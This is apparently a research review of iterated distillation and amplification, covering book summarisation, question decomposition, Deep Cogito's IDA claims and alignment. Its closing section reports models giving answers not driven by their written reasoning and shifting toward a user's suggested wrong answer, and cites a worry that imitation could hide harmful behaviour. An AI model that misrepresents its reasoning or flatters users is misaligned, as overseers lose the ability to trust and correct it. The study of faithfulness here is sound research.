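The researchers tested the system on the 40 most popular books of 2020, none of which the model had seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated each other's summaries and the model's out of 7. Over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15 per cent received a 5, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. On BookSum, a set of book summaries, the best version scored 43.2 for word overlap with a reference summary, compared with 39.5 for the best earlier system that wrote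 its own sentences.

The best version had trained on only the opening of each book, which meant 10 to 13 sections and one summary that combined them. A version trained on every level scored 41.5. The last model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before it. This is discouraging for IDA, whose promise depends on later rounds improving the model. Wu and colleagues suspected that errors from lower levels compounded, and that training was harder because the input to the higher levels came from a different model each time. They had also chosen the training order informally, so a better order might have helped.

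Other failures came from the decomposition itself. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for "their hand", meaning a dance, but a model that saw only that passage reported a marriage proposal. Ought's judges had made the same kind of mistake with the "kids" in the film review. Some themes also never reach the top of the tree, because the details that slowly build up love or resentment may each be too minor for a chapter summary.

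### Splitting questions without training on the answers

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought later used language models to answer questions about scientific papers for Elicit, its research assistant. A developer writes a program that makes several calls to a language model and runs it on papers for which the correct answers are known. The developer then looks through a record of the calls, finds the step that failed, rewrites it, and runs the program again. The name sounds like IDA, but each round improves the developer's program rather than the model.

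One program's accuracy at describing the placebo used in a medical trial rose from 25 to 65 per cent (from 5 to 13 of 20 papers). Accuracy at describing how well participants had followed their treatment rose from 53 to 70 per cent, and accuracy on questions about language-processing papers rose from 38 to 69 per cent.

Results on a simpler question, whether a trial used a placebo at all, show what produced some of these gains. Reppert and colleagues raised accuracy on this question from 71 to 98 per cent with a program that combined two approaches. One followed their own reasoning by listing the groups of participants, describing each group, and deciding whether any received a placebo. The other asked about every paragraph separately and pooled the answers. Almost all of the improvement came from the second approach. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94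 per cent, but only 10 per cent on describing the placebo. The result is therefore better evidence about helping a model to use a long document than about reproducing human reasoning in small steps.

The researchers fine-tuned small models to pick out relevant passages, using labels that experts had checked, but they didn't train a model on the program's final answers. To turn the project into IDA, they would have had to train a model to describe the placebo directly from the paper, then use that model as a component in the next program.

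*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) had a model split the questions as well as answer them. The model was built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and the paper compared several ways of prompting it on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In "chain of thought", the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In "factored decomposition", it writes subquestions, and separate copies answer each one without seeing the original question. For example, if the question is whether The Shins formed before Paramore, one copy gives the year The Shins formed (1996) and another gives the year Paramore did (2004). The model then uses the two years to answer the original question.

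| Method | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Answering directly, without examples | 72.8 |
| Answering directly, after seeing examples | 79.7 |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8 |
| Subquestions and answers in one continuous text | 85.6 |
| Chain of thought | 86.0 |

Factored decomposition produced better answers than asking directly, but not better than ordinary chain of thought. Some subquestions made no sense without the original question, which the copy of the model answering them hadn't been given, and the model sometimes generated the same subquestions again without fixing them. Chain of thought, which gives the model access to everything while it works, would have been the best source of answers to distil into a new model.

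The factored prompts are a clear case of factored cognition. They also count as amplification in Christiano's sense, which requires only that several calls to a system do better than one. They aren't IDA, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues distinguished IDA from factored cognition. The researchers cited the 2018 toy experiments as work that distils improved answers back into the model, and cited Ought separately for the factored cognition hypothesis.

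Looser definitions remove this distinction. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* does not require distillation for IDA, so under its definition a prompt that splits a question is IDA even if nobody trains a model on the answers. The word "amplification" is used more broadly still. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it in its title for improvement at inference time, when a finished model is answering questions. That is a fair use of Christiano's word, but such an improvement is evidence about the amplification half of IDA at most.

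More recent work suggests that decomposition is most useful when ordinary code can take over part of the task. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) tested nine models, from one with 494 million parameters to a leading commercial model. Code handled the parts with a definite procedure, and the models did the rest. All nine scored the same on the decomposed subtasks, without any special training. On the one task that didn't decompose, scores still depended on the model. As in Elkins's demonstration with the lambda calculus, small steps are enough once somebody can specify them.

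A model can learn every step of a task and still fail to combine them. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, separately on the three steps of a chess task: converting a position from a compact code into a drawn board, reasoning about the board, and converting the result back. The model got almost none of the full tasks exactly right, compared with 91 per cent when it was trained on the full task. This supports the part of IDA that trains the next model on complete answers.

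### What developers have called IDA since 2025

Developers now routinely train models to reason at length, and some have begun to call the next step IDA. The argument for this draws on AlphaGo Zero. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested, but did not test, that a language model could reason for a long time, learn to give its answers more directly, and then reason again from a better starting point. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero had gone through 1,960 rounds of amplification and distillation, but his figures of 4.9 million games, with 25,000 before each distillation, give 196.

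A month later, Deep Cogito released five open models and said it had trained them with IDA. The company's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) describes amplification as any subroutine that reaches a better answer, usually by using more computation. Its examples are writing out reasoning, checking answers and sampling several responses. Distillation then trains the model to produce the improved result by itself. The description includes no human who divides up tasks or coordinates copies of the model.

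The company reported that its 70-billion-parameter model outperformed Meta's Llama 3.3 of the same size, and that a small team had developed the models in about 75 days. It acknowledged that most of the improvement in using software tools arose because Meta hadn't properly trained Llama to use them. In July, Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) announced four more models. The company said that the largest matched a version of DeepSeek's R1 while using reasoning 60 per cent shorter, and that all the models together had cost less than $3.5 million to train. Neither announcement gives the number of rounds or compares several rounds with one, so readers can't tell how much the repetition contributed.

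The method's structure fits Christiano's framework, which doesn't require a human. But Deep Cogito doesn't explain how the method meets his condition that the process either start with something aligned or use an amplification step that works from any starting point.

The company's reason for using the loop also differs from Christiano's. It calls IDA an alignment strategy "not upper bounded by overseer intelligence", and VentureBeat's *New open source AI company Deep Cogito releases first models* described it as a way to remove dependence on human or fixed teacher models. In Christiano's plan, amplification is meant to make the overseer strong enough to supervise the next model.

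*SAGE-32B* (2026) uses the words "Distillation and Amplification" for something further from the original. Its developers used a stronger model from DeepSeek to generate 5 million examples of multi-step computer tasks, then trained a smaller model on them. For every correct instruction to another program, they added three plausible mistakes, such as text where a number belonged, and the smaller model learned to recognise them. In a later stage, a teacher criticised the smaller model's failed attempts, and the model learned to produce corrected versions. The teacher's help amplifies the smaller model in a sense, but this method needs a stronger expert from the start, and Christiano devised IDA for the case where none exists.

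*EnsemW2S* (2025) came closer to IDA's structure, but called its approach weak-to-strong generalisation. It combined several weak models, merging their predictions one token at a time, and used the result to supervise a stronger model. As in IDA, a group that does better than its members trained a successor, but *EnsemW2S* didn't split the task into parts. *Expert Survey* (2025) describes IDA as weaker AIs teaching smarter successors, which fits this method, but also as decomposing complex tasks into simpler subtasks, which doesn't.

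| Work | Label it uses | Who or what runs it? | Does anyone decompose the task? | Does anyone train a model on the result? | Training signal | Does the cycle of training repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Iterated amplification | A program and two models | Yes | Yes | Imitation | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues | An instance of iterated amplification | Labellers and a model | Yes, by a fixed rule | Yes, on each step but not on the whole task | Imitation, then reward | Yes |
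| Reppert and colleagues | Iterated decomposition | A developer's program and models | Yes | No | None from the composed answers | No; the developer revises the program |
| Radhakrishnan and colleagues | Factored decomposition | Copies of a model | Yes | No | None | No |
| *Decompose, Don't Expand* | Decomposition | Code and models | Yes | No | None | No |
| Deep Cogito | IDA | A model using extra computation | Not necessarily | Yes | Imitation of its own improved results | Yes, according to the company |
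| *SAGE-32B* | Distillation and Amplification | A stronger teacher and a student | Not as part of the method | Yes | Imitation of the teacher and of corrected attempts | In stages |
| *EnsemW2S* | Weak-to-strong generalisation | Several weak models and a stronger one | No | Yes | Imitation of the combined models | For the weak models |

Only the 2018 toy experiments have all the parts of IDA as most introductions describe it, and a program played the human in them. None of the eight experiments tested HCH itself, which nobody can run, or an approval-directed agent, although the labellers who compared book summaries rated a model's work much as Hugh rates Arthur's actions.

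### Capability and alignment

Most of these results measure capability, such as how many answers were right, how good a summary was, or how a model ranked on a benchmark. Cotra's conditions also require amplification and distillation to preserve alignment, and a benchmark score can't show that. Deep Cogito calls its method an alignment strategy, but its published results are for coding, reasoning, tool use and similar abilities.

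The toy experiments of 2018 come slightly closer. Their model learned what counted as a good answer from the way the program combined smaller answers, with no separate reward. But the program added numbers or followed routes and had no values, so the experiments couldn't test whether a successor would preserve them. Nothing in the training encouraged deception either, so it didn't test Yudkowsky's worry that an inexact imitation might hide harmful behaviour.

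Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a model's written reasoning produces its answer, which matters for oversight. They inserted a mistake into the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. It changed for 9.6 per cent of questions with chain of thought and 33.6 per cent with factored decomposition. The low figure for chain of thought suggests that the model was often ignoring what it had written.

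They also added a remark in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 21.3 percentage points with chain of thought, but by only 9.2 with factored decomposition. The copies that answered the subquestions never saw the suggestion, because of the same isolation that made some subquestions unanswerable. This is good evidence that dividing up a question can make a model's reasoning easier to trust, although it comes from one model and four sets of questions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues could not observe the model's actual reasoning either, so they inferred it from changes in the answers.

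*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) is relevant to one fear about distillation, that a small fault might grow with every round. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, and the paper found that repeated training on model outputs mostly does not strengthen a model's traits. This is mildly reassuring, but each round of IDA is supposed to produce a more capable model than the last, and Armstrong worried about what an agent would do with powers its predecessor lacked. In the research the paper draws on, "amplification" also often means the growth of a bias, which is almost the opposite of what Christiano hoped for.

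Distillation could also undo the benefit that Radhakrishnan and colleagues found. Their method leaves a list of subquestions and answers that a person can check. IDA discards the decomposition once the next model has learned to answer directly. Deep Cogito's models learn to guess where their reasoning would lead, and the company presents the shorter reasoning that results as an achievement. A model trained this way on the question about the two bands might answer "Yes" without giving either date.
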